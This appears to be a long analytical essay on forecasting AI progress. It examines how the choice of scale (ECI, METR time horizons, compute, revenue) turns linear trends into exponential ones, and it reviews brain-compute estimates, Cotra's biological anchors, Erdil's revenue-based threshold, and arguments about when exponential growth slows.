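GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored about 24 points higher on the ECI. On METR's second set of tasks, the time horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to about three and a half hours for GPT-5, which is nearly six doublings. Each doubling of the time horizon therefore corresponds to about four ECI points, so the same progress looks linear on the ECI and exponential when measured by time horizon.

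Ho and colleagues estimated the conversion directly, using models that had both measurements:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. The overall fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit.

A short calculation shows why such a conversion can turn any straight line into an exponential curve. Suppose an index x rises by b every year:

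x = x₀ + bt

Now define a new scale, y = e^(kx), with any positive k. Substituting for x gives:

y = e^(kx₀) · e^(kbt)

This is exponential growth at the rate kb, with a doubling time of ln 2 / (kb), or 4.1 months when k = 3.69 and b = 0.55. Conversely, labelling each level of ability with the date when AI first reached it makes any steadily rising trend straight, because progress on that scale is exactly one year per year.

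Nguyen and Fithian found something similar in METR's own data, using a statistical model that estimates each AI's ability from the tasks it solved, without converting that ability into human time. After they shifted and stretched these estimates to match METR's chart, the estimates were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. The straight line on that chart could therefore equally well represent linear growth in ability.

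"Twice as fast" also means different things on different scales. If an index starts to gain twice as many points a year, the doubling time of the time horizon halves. Ho and colleagues found that the best models' yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024. By their formula, the horizon's doubling time should have fallen from about 6.4 months to 3.3, close to the change METR measured.

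There may have been another acceleration since then. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on a METR study of Anthropic's internal data, published on 5 November. Anthropic's benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the earlier evidence from July, Mythos had looked like a single jump followed by a return to the old rate. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in development, but called that estimate highly uncertain and noted that the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

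### What the unit does to a forecast

As with Xu's investment, the share of the distance that AI has covered depends on the scale. If the target is, for example, a month of work (about 10,000 minutes), GPT-5 was about 2 per cent of the way there measured in minutes, but half of the way measured in doublings from GPT-4.

The forecast depends on whether the horizon grows linearly or exponentially. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, it grew by about 208 minutes in 29 months. If it keeps gaining the same number of minutes each month, it will reach the target in another 114 years, but if it keeps doubling as often as it did over that period, it will take 28 months. Both forecasts use the same two measurements and assume steady progress.

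On METR's tasks, later measurements fit growth by doublings better than linear growth in minutes. Linear growth would have given a horizon of about five hours by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out, and doublings would have given about 21 hours. METR's update put models like Astra at around a working week. Minutes were the wrong unit for a linear forecast, but a forecaster could have drawn a straight line on the ECI instead, converted the result into hours, and reached much the same answer as with doublings.

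### From compute to capability

With the results from Ho and colleagues, it is possible to compare inputs and outputs directly. They found that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F when the algorithms stay the same:

C = 0.168 · ln F + constant

Substituting this into their formula for the time horizon gives another power law:

time horizon ∝ F^0.62

The exponent is 3.69 × 0.168. The table applies the three relationships to a thousandfold increase in compute.

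| Measure | Effect of 1,000 times the compute |
|---|---|
| Loss, with an exponent of 0.05 | Falls by 29% |
| Capability on Ho and colleagues' scale | Rises by 1.16, slightly more than from GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| Time horizon | Grows about 70-fold |

The last row is a rough estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.168 from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, which individually gave values from 0.12 to 0.20. Across that range, the horizon would grow between 20-fold and 160-fold. All three families also predate models that reason at length before answering.

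On these figures, developers need about three times as much compute for each doubling of the horizon. Compute and the horizon both grow exponentially, but compute has to grow faster. Chipmakers similarly needed ever more researchers to keep transistor counts doubling. Better algorithms reduce the extra hardware required. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that they lower the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about six each year. That estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from no reduction to a factor of 50.

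### "5000 times more capable"

Some writers treat the time horizon as a measure of general capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) projects that AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030". The projection extends the 2019 to 2025 trend in METR's time horizons at 80 per cent success, which doubled about every seven months. The arithmetic is right, since 5,000 is a little over twelve doublings, which take about seven years at that rate.

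The 5,000-fold growth is in the length of the software tasks an AI can complete. If GPT-4 could complete one-minute tasks with 80 per cent success, an AI with 5,000 times its horizon could complete tasks of about two working weeks. An employer would find that a huge improvement, but few people would call a colleague who can handle a two-week project 5,000 times more capable than one who can handle only a one-minute task.

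The number also depends entirely on the scale, as a comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5 shows.

| Scale | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 126 | 150 | 1.2 |
| Ho and colleagues' original scale | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.7 |
| Share of a test of ten cognitive abilities | 27% | 57% | 2.1 |
| Time horizon at 50% success | 4 minutes | 3.5 hours | About 50 |

The third row comes from O'Neill and colleagues' own paper, which cites the test as a measure of progress towards human-level ability. The maximum score is 100 per cent, so by that measure no AI could be more than 3.7 times as capable as GPT-4. The first two ratios are meaningless because their scales have arbitrary zeros. Minutes have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one task is 5,000 times as long as another.

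The projection may even underestimate how quickly task length will grow. With task length doubling every four months since mid-2024, the 5,000-fold increase would arrive around the end of 2027. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the trend applies to real-world tasks.

### Choosing a scale

A scale on which progress forms a straight line makes forecasting easier. It is a better measure of capability only if equal steps on it also correspond to something meaningful outside the chart.

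One option is to measure capability by the difficulty of the tasks AI can complete. Nguyen and Fithian's results support measuring difficulty in doublings of human time for most of METR's software tasks, because each doubling makes a task harder for AI by a similar amount. But they cite other work in which human time was a poor guide to AI's success at understanding videos and at a broad range of economically relevant tasks. They also see no reason to assume that the relationship will stay the same for tasks longer than those METR has tested.

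Capability could also be measured by economic value, which matters more for transformative AI. If an AI's work is worth whatever a human would have earned in the same time, a task twice as long is worth twice as much. Ben West raised this possibility in the discussion with Ord and called it an implausible simplification. Value could grow faster than task length, since a business may gain far more from an AI that can finish a project than from one that does most of it. It could also grow more slowly if the longest tasks are rare.

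West cited OpenAI's figures, which show compute and revenue both roughly tripling each year. If compute caused the revenue, value would be almost proportional to compute, a far better return than the scaling law for the loss suggests. Ord thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute the company could afford. A few years of parallel growth are consistent with either explanation.

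The choice of tasks may matter more than the choice of unit. METR's human testers start each task without knowing the project, and Wiblin suggests that someone familiar with the software might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. Cutting every horizon to a tenth would delay each milestone by 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the recent pace, but leave the doubling time unchanged.

Forecasts would face a bigger problem if AI improved more slowly at other kinds of work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* draws its evidence from how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It reports that the time horizon on OpenAI's own work, at 80 per cent success, grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. A few months is a short record, and real projects are harder to score than test tasks. But if the difference in growth rates persists,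 the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work will keep widening.

METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these don't yet give a growth rate. According to Wiblin, one of the most important open questions in forecasting is whether the gap between well-defined and messy tasks is shrinking or growing. Wiblin also points out that nobody has a common scale for measuring both.

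## How far away the threshold is

Forecasting a date from any trend requires a threshold measured on the same scale as the trend. The time horizon may be doubling every four months, but a forecaster also has to say how long a horizon transformative AI would need.

If the threshold is really k times as high as the forecaster assumed, the extra wait under exponential growth is:

extra wait = doubling time · log₂ k

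If the threshold is a thousand times higher than a forecast assumes, an exponential trend needs about ten more doublings to reach it. That takes a little over three years if the quantity doubles every four months, and 20 years if it doubles every two years. On a linear trend, the same error multiplies the wait by about a thousand, so a forecast of ten years becomes roughly ten thousand years.

Unfortunately, a factor of a thousand is small compared with the disagreement over where the threshold lies.

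### The computing power of a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the human brain as his threshold and asked when computers would match it. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that his estimate of the brain's computing power rose from 10^12 operations a second in the 1970s to 10^13 in the 1980s and 10^14 in the 1990s. He based the first figure on a count of switching operations in the brain, and the other two on a comparison of robot vision programs with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

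Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gives the steps behind the last figure:

1. The retina checks about a million points of an image for edges and movement, ten times a second.
2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 10^14 instructions a second.

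The increase from 10^13 to 10^14 came from the third step. Moravec had previously scaled up by the number of neurons, but switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. At one doubling every two years, the switch makes the date almost seven years later.

He checked his result against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. Deep Blue had about a thirtieth of the power he attributed to a brain, and he thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This match is weak support for his estimate, because nobody had measured the share Kasparov used. If his estimate for the brain had been ten times higher, a share of one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

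Moravec's threshold also included a price. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of his target, but he didn't expect anyone to spend $20 million to imitate one person. He based his forecast on a computer costing about $1,000, which put his date in the 2020s. That price drop is a factor of 20,000, or about 14 more doublings of price-performance.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) gives Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power as 2 × 10^16 operations a second. This is 200 times Moravec's estimate, so computing power would have to double nearly eight more times to reach it.

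*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives a later and more careful estimate, but it still covers a wide range. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered several methods. The one he trusted most starts by counting the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP a second.

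Carlsmith thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the brain's abilities require more than 10^21. He also found that Moravec had left out much of what the retina does, such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Estimates based on neural networks that predict the retina's signals more fully range from 10^16 to 10^20 for the whole brain, though he was very unsure of those numbers.

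Computers had already passed most of these thresholds by 2020. Carlsmith notes that a chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 FLOP a second, and that Fugaku, a supercomputer costing about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17. Human-level AI had not arrived, so having the hardware to run a brain's worth of computation was not sufficient. Carlsmith points out that developers also need the compute to train an AI system, which means running it many times.

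### Biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, a forecast for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra (2020) moved the threshold from the compute needed to run AI to the compute needed to train it. She presented the report as unfinished work that might well contain errors. She estimated the compute required with 2020 algorithms from six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors.

According to Epoch AI's summary of the anchors, the lifetime anchor counts the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32. Cotra adjusted it upwards, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The evolution anchor is the 10^41 FLOP that Xu compared with Hanson's forecast. Cotra reached that figure by assuming that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as much as a roundworm.

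Three more anchors assume a neural network with roughly the processing power of a brain. They estimate its training compute as:

training compute = (FLOP per second of experience) · (number of examples) · (seconds of experience per example)

The last factor is the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate when learning to predict the next word but may take years when learning to run a company. Cotra considered values from one second to a billion seconds, or about 32 years, and called the horizon length her largest source of uncertainty. The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

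To convert estimates of required compute into dates, Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years, that spending would double every two years after 2025, and that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Together, these rates imply that effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. She expected faster growth before 2025 and, later, limits on spending and price improvements.

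*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. Training compute had grown 3.6-fold a year and algorithms had become three times as efficient each year, so effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year. According to the review, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. That figure is higher than her long-run assumptions imply, but still far below the measured growth.

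The table shows how long training compute would take to grow from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to the anchors at each growth rate. The years come from simple arithmetic and don't account for any limits on growth.

| Anchor | Median compute (FLOP) | Cotra's weight | Years from 2020 at 2.5-fold a year | Years from 2020 at 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% | 13 | 5 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 15% | 23 | 9 |
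| Genome | 10^33 | 10% | 25 | 10 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% | 29 | 11 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 20% | 35 | 14 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% | 45 | 17 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 per cent of probability to the possibility that every anchor is too low. Her median date was about 2050, close to the date that the medium-horizon anchor gives at the slower rate, which is 29 years away. At the faster rate, the same anchor gives 2031.

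The anchors span thirteen orders of magnitude, which takes 33 years of growth at the slower rate and 13 at the faster one. Correcting the growth rate moves the medium-horizon date by 18 years, more than switching to the evolution anchor would. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the forecast, because the high and low anchors cancel out.

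The largest error was in algorithmic progress, the input on which Cotra said she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could not work on that goal directly. This adjustment made the error worse, but keeping the 16-month halving time would have brought the medium-horizon date forward only to about 2043. Later research found that the measured pace of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task, and the 2012 program was an easy one to match.

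Marius Hobbhahn, whose critique the review also cites, objected that Cotra had entered inputs such as algorithmic progress as single values. Giving each a range would have shown how much the forecast depended on them. Her forecast included wide uncertainty about the threshold but too little about how quickly AI would approach it. The corrected date is also uncertain, because newer estimates of algorithmic progress, such as Ho and colleagues', are still very uncertain.

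### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to using the brain as a threshold at all. He argued that the arrival of AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first but not the second, and they know almost nothing about the third.

Yudkowsky compared the method with a forecast based on energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He expects them to use computation just as differently, and thinks comparing their computation seems reasonable only because nobody yet understands how either produces intelligence.

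Yudkowsky also argued that an estimate based on today's methods will tend to be too high, because knowledge accumulates. He doubted, too, that Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress fitted the past. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* calculates that, under her assumptions, researchers using the techniques of 2006 could have matched the AI of 2021 with about fifty times the compute, which he thought implausible.

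He was right that Cotra's model underestimated the pace of progress. But he expected researchers to find a route that her model couldn't describe, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that this had not happened by early 2026. Capability had continued to rise fairly predictably with effective compute. This makes compute a better scale for forecasting than watts, though it doesn't show how much compute human-level AI would require.

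The anchors can also be used more modestly, as upper limits. Xu, for example, argues that AI should not need vastly more compute than evolution did. Jennifer Lin disputes even this. To repeat evolution's search on a computer, researchers would have to specify a set of possible designs that contains a general intelligence and that a program can search efficiently, which nobody knows how to do. She also doubts that the architectures of 2022 would reach human level just by getting larger. If she is right, enough compute could be available long before anyone knows how to use it to reach human level.

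### A threshold in dollars

Ege Erdil at first measures AI by its economic effects rather than by comparing it to the brain. His milestone is the full automation of remote work, meaning every job that people can do from home. This is narrower than human-level AI in that a job may not use every human ability, but it requires AI to do the work reliably enough for someone to pay for it.

He found no benchmark that measures progress towards this milestone. Extrapolating the share of American income that goes to workers would put it a century or more away. He chose revenue instead, and estimated how much AI would earn if it did all remote work:

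1. Workers receive about 60 per cent of American economic output, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46 per cent of wages. Together this comes to about 7.4 trillion dollars a year.
2. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly 30 trillion.
3. Other countries have fewer jobs of this kind, so Erdil reduced the total to 20 trillion.

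Erdil then extrapolated Nvidia's revenue to that level along three curves. Nvidia publishes its results every quarter, and most of the companies building AI are its customers.

The linear curve continues the rise he saw from early 2023 onwards, when annualised revenue grew by about 20 billion dollars every quarter. At that pace, revenue would take about 250 years to reach 20 trillion dollars. The geometric, or exponential, curve reaches that level in seven or eight years. His preferred curve takes decades, because the growth rate falls by about 30 per cent each time revenue doubles, making each doubling take about 1.4 times as long as the one before.

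Erdil rejects the geometric curve because growth this fast seldom lasts. In the 1990s, the revenue of Internet companies doubled every year on average, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion. Growth then slowed tenfold, so a forecast that extended the trend in 1999 would soon have failed despite nine years of strong evidence. After inflation, revenue has doubled at most twice since 2000.

He considers the linear curve much too pessimistic because he expects growth to speed up once AI has automated enough of the economy to pay for its own expansion. His median estimate was about 20 years, and he gave a 30 per cent chance of reaching the milestone within ten.

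A second calculation, based on the computing power of the brain, also supports Erdil's figure of 20 years. He thinks AI will at first need at least as much compute as the people it replaces. If each brain performs 10^15 FLOP a second, the world's 8.3 billion people have about 8 × 10^24 between them. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together had about 4 × 10^21. If chip prices keep falling as they have and annual spending reaches 10 trillion dollars, he calculates that in 20 years AI will have about 10^26, well above the total for all human brains.

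The gap at the end of 2024 was a factor of about 2,000, or eleven doublings. If the stock of chips triples every year, as Wiblin reports for AI compute as a whole, the gap closes in seven years rather than twenty. At that rate, Carlsmith's range for the brain, from 10^13 to 10^17, gives between three and eleven years. The forecast therefore depends on both the brain estimate and whether the stock of chips can keep growing that fast.

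### Seven quarters later

When Erdil wrote, Nvidia's latest published results were for the quarter to January 2025. Seven quarters later, Nvidia reported revenue of 115.8 billion dollars for the quarter to October 2026, an annual rate of about 463 billion.

The linear curve has clearly been too low so far. On that curve, Nvidia's annualised revenue would have grown by 140 billion dollars over the seven quarters. It grew by 235 billion in the last four alone, nearly three times the linear pace.

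The next table applies all three kinds of growth to those last four quarters, starting from 57.0 billion dollars in the quarter to October 2025, or 228 billion annualised. The projections are calculated from Erdil's assumptions, but he did not publish them. The slowing and geometric curves both start at a rate of one doubling a year.

| Growth from October 2025 | Annualised revenue in October 2026 (billions of dollars) |
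|---|---|
| Linear, adding 20 billion a quarter | 308 |
| Slowing by 30% with each doubling | 412 |
| Geometric, doubling every year | 456 |
| Actual | 463 |

Nvidia's revenue grew slightly faster than the geometric curve. Erdil had seen growth rates falling in the company's reports, but revenue rose by 20 per cent in the latest quarter, a rate that would double it again in a year if it continued.

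Even so, revenue has to grow by another factor of 43, or 5.4 doublings, to reach 20 trillion dollars. It doubled only once in the last four quarters. The table shows how long the remaining growth would take from October 2026 and how much that time depends on the threshold.

| Threshold (dollars a year) | Doubling every year | Slowing by 30% with each doubling | Adding 20 billion a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
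| 2 trillion | 2 years | 3 years | 19 years |
| 20 trillion | 5 years | 17 years | 244 years |
| 30 trillion | 6 years | 21 years | 369 years |

The slowing and geometric projections for October 2026 differed by only about 10 per cent, but they reach 20 trillion dollars more than a decade apart. One good year can't rule out a slowdown that starts later, but it does bring the slowing forecast's date closer. A slowdown starting in October 2025 would have put the milestone about 25 years away. Starting it a year later brings the date forward by more than seven years, because revenue doubled in the meantime without any slowdown.

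At 20 trillion dollars, Nvidia's revenue would equal nearly a fifth of the world's current output, so customers could hardly keep doubling their spending up to that point unless the economy also grew much faster.

Nvidia's revenue may also be the wrong quantity to extrapolate. The 20 trillion is what employers now pay people for remote work, while Nvidia's revenue is what companies pay for chips, often years before those chips generate any income. The combined revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic were on course to reach by the end of 2026 is less than half of Nvidia's, and it would have to grow about 100-fold to reach 20 trillion.

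Prices also complicate the comparison. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, so stronger competition could reduce its revenue even as AI did more work. Competition among AI companies might likewise lower prices until AI does all remote work for a tenth of today's wages. The correct threshold would then be 2 trillion dollars, which even the slowing curve would reach in about three years. But revenue could also reach 2 trillion dollars if AI did only a tenth of remote work at today's wages, so revenue alone wouldn't be enough to tell whether AI had reached the milestone.

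In Erdil's own data, revenue follows ability only loosely. The AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent chip in early 2025, roughly the same as in early 2023, although the models had become far more capable. Nearly all the growth in revenue had come from running more chips.

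## When exponential growth slows

The usual objection to exponential forecasts is that growth always slows eventually, as Erdil expects Nvidia's to do. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* (2025) agrees that history shows this and asks how many doublings AI has left. It suggests the limit could be environmental, such as demand for power and water, or financial, perhaps after a war or disappointing revenue.

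*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* lists five possible limits, any one of which would be enough to end exponential growth: computing power, algorithms, training data, the pace of science and the unpredictability of the world. The essay argues that AI developers already use much of the best text, and that new knowledge requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. It predicts that AI will level off near the ability of a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows.

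A commenter on the essay also expects an S-curve, but one that flattens far above human level. People learn from much less data than language models do, so more efficient algorithms must be possible. Human brains also have limits that computers don't, such as slow neurons and a skull that has to fit through the birth canal.

The height of the ceiling matters more than its existence. If the ceiling is twice as high as the threshold, an S-curve reaches the threshold only one doubling time later than an exponential would, which is a four-month delay for a quantity that doubles every four months. A ceiling rules out human-level AI only if it is below human level.

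### Growth that stopped

Companies that had built for further doublings were hit hardest when Internet revenue growth slowed tenfold after the 1990s. According to Fortune (2025), 85 to 95 per cent of the optical fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash. Revenue at Ciena, which makes equipment for fibre networks, fell from $1.6 billion to $300 million.

The air speed record, by contrast, has stood at about 3,500 kilometres an hour since 1976 because nobody has had enough reason to pay for the next generation of engines. Scott Alexander's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) describes three or four earlier generations, each of which took over when the previous one reached its limits. Higher speeds were physically possible, since a rocket plane, the X-15, had flown about twice as fast in 1967.

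*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) uses the storage capacity of Apple's iPod as an example of exponential growth that slowed. According to Inverse, the largest iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2003 and 160 in 2007, a doubling every year. At that rate, a device would have held about 160,000 gigabytes in 2017. The largest iPhone that year had 256, partly because few customers wanted more.

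Brooks had once made this kind of forecast himself. In *The Other Exponentials* (MIT Technology Review, 2004), he calculated that if iPod memory kept doubling every year, people would carry 20 million gigabytes in their pockets twenty years later. The largest iPhone of 2024 held about 1,000 gigabytes, so the forecast was about 20,000 times too high. He also extrapolated the falling cost of DNA sequencing to $32,000 per human genome by 2020, which proved too cautious because the actual cost by then was about $1,000.

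Brooks applied the lesson to AI in 2017. He argued that the success of deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, was an isolated event that took thirty years to develop, and that no law determines how often such events happen. Language models and then reasoning models have since kept progress going, but that doesn't guarantee another advance on the same scale.

Anthropic's revenue is a more extreme example. Wiblin reports that it grew at an annualised rate of 8,400 per cent over five and a half months, to 47 billion dollars a year in May 2026. At that rate, it would equal world output in early 2028. Wiblin warns that such short periods make the figures unreliable. The same rate would take Anthropic to about 630 billion dollars by the end of 2026, roughly three times what he expects for Anthropic and OpenAI together.

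This revenue growth must slow within two years because world output is limited. But that limit doesn't determine whether revenue will level off at 100 billion dollars or 10 trillion, and the two would have very different implications for transformative AI.

### Why the turning point is hard to see

Suppose a time horizon follows a logistic curve and starts out doubling every four months. When it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, the doubling time has risen only to 4.4 months, but the inflection point is about a year away. A forecaster would have little chance of noticing this slowdown, because it is half the size of the change in METR's estimate of the doubling time that came just from changing its tasks.

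Even experts in a technology can fail to predict when its growth will slow. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) describes how the chip industry's 2002 roadmap projected rising clock speeds up to 2016, but the exponential trend ended in 2004. Kurzweil's book still included the projection in 2005.

Sceptics also have trouble predicting when exponential growth will slow. Frase (2011), in *The Perils of Extrapolation*, criticised a book about automation for extending Moore's law indefinitely. He was right that the trend can't last forever, but transistor counts kept doubling about every two years until at least 2024.

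### The S-curve fitted to METR's data

In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI might already be past its turning point. Their preprint, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They first fitted a simple S-curve:

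h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing. The best fit put the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, at 6 June 2025. METR measured horizons of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3, released that April, and just under two hours for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. The fitted curve therefore levels off between three and four hours.

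Their second model separates a system's basic ability from what it gains by reasoning before it answers:

h = γ₁ · base(d) · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning(d))

Both components, basic ability and reasoning, follow S-curves, and the reasoning component applies only to models trained to reason. In this fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The fitted curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens.

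The preprint also proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and keeps rising, at a declining percentage rate, until the last curve flattens. On this view, extrapolating METR's trend means assuming that breakthroughs will keep arriving. Kurzweil made the same assumption about computing hardware.

The simple S-curve fitted the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes, whereas METR had fitted its curve to logarithms. Predicting 18 minutes for a model that manages 9 is wrong by a factor of two but adds only 81 to the squared error, while predicting 150 minutes for one that manages 162 is wrong by only 7 per cent but adds 144. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they had tested their curves only on the data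 used to fit them.

Newer models soon passed the simple curve's ceiling. METR's revised tasks had raised the estimate of GPT-5's horizon by 55 per cent, and the same adjustment puts the ceiling at about five or six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, at an estimated 12 hours, was probably above that, and the best models of the autumn, at around a working week, were far above it.

The second model did little better. It had already begun to fall below METR's original trend, whose seven-month doubling time would have given a horizon of only about eight hours by September 2026. The exponential forecast was also much too low, but it was closer.

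This is almost certainly the paper that Astral Codex Ten ranks first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame" (a sigmoid is an S-curve). Alexander describes a paper from early 2026 in which "a team from Wharton" fitted different curves to METR's chart. The date, data and method all match, and two of the three researchers work at Wharton, the university's business school. Alexander says the researchers predicted the plateau as the likely outcome, but they called it a plausible alternative and wrote that they were not trying to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

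### Slowdowns forecast too early

Alexander gives second place to the solar power forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Year after year, the report forecast that new installations would level off or fall slightly, but they kept growing. Third place goes to United Nations projections for countries with falling birth rates. Each projection showed the decline easing almost immediately, but the decline usually continued. South Korea's birth rate may finally have levelled off, while those of Colombia and Chile are still falling.

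These examples show that a forecaster can be right that a trend will eventually slow and still be wrong for many years. They don't show that people predict slowdowns too early more often than too late, because Alexander collected only premature predictions. A similar collection of trends that people extended too far could include clock speeds and iPod memory.

### Lindy's law

Alexander thinks the best way to predict a turning point is to understand what drives the trend. He recommends that forecasters who don't understand this use Lindy's law, the rule that something will last about as long again as it already has. He dates the rapid improvement of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old, and calculates a 22 per cent chance that it will end within the next two years.

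The figure follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Let s be the trend's age and T its total lifetime. The share of its life that has passed, s/T, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend lasts at least x more years if that share is below s/(s + x), so:

chance of lasting x more years = s / (s + x)

Under this formula, a trend that has lasted seven years (s = 7) has a 7/9, or 78 per cent, chance of lasting at least two more (x = 2), and a 22 per cent chance of ending sooner. Its chance of lasting at least another seven years is exactly half, so the median remaining lifetime is seven years. The average is infinite, because the formula gives enough weight to extremely long lifetimes.

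Under Lindy's law, the chance that a trend will change soon depends on when it began. Alexander counts from the last time the trend changed shape, but the time horizon has been doubling every four months only since mid-2024. By late 2026 that trend was about 2.4 years old, so the chance of a change within two years was about 45 per cent. The change could also be another acceleration, since Lindy's law does not predict its direction.

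The assumption that we observe a trend at a random moment is also doubtful. People pay attention to a trend when it is remarkable, which may tend to happen at a particular stage. Some things also have a natural lifespan. Nobody expects a 90-year-old to live to 180, because we know how long people live.

Alexander accepts that knowledge of causes should override the rule, and admits that he doesn't know what its probability distribution means when applied to AI. He challenges people who confidently predict a plateau either to explain what will cause it or to say why they reject the default.

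### What drives the growth of training compute

Compute is the best place to look for such a cause, because people can count chips, money and power stations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of leading language models grows fivefold each year, doubling every 5.2 months. The compute in a training run is:

compute = spending on chips · computing power per dollar · length of the run

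Here spending means the purchase price of the chips, and computing power per dollar means how fast a dollar's worth of chips can calculate. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs get about 1.4 times longer each year. Wiblin's figure of a 30 per cent annual fall in the cost of compute implies that a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much compute each year. Dividing the fivefold growth by both figures gives the growth in spending.

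| Component | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 2.5 times | 57% |
| Computing power per dollar | 1.4 times | 22% |
| Length of training runs | 1.4 times | 21% |

The split is approximate because the figures come from different datasets. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. Developers also use slightly more of their chips' capacity each year, but Epoch AI has data on this for only 22 models.

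The length of training runs will probably stop growing first. At the current pace, the longest run would last a year by around 2029, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI considers runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions. A developer that starts a very long run commits itself to the methods and chips available at the time, while a competitor that starts later can use better ones and may finish first.

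### How long spending can grow

Wiblin's figure of 600 billion dollars for AI infrastructure in 2026 is roughly half a per cent of world output. If this spending grew 2.5-fold every year and world output stayed the same, it would reach 3.4 per cent of output in 2028, 8.5 per cent in 2029 and 21 per cent in 2030. Total world investment, including houses, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of output. Spending therefore cannot keep growing at this pace beyond about 2030 unless AI makes the world economy grow much faster.

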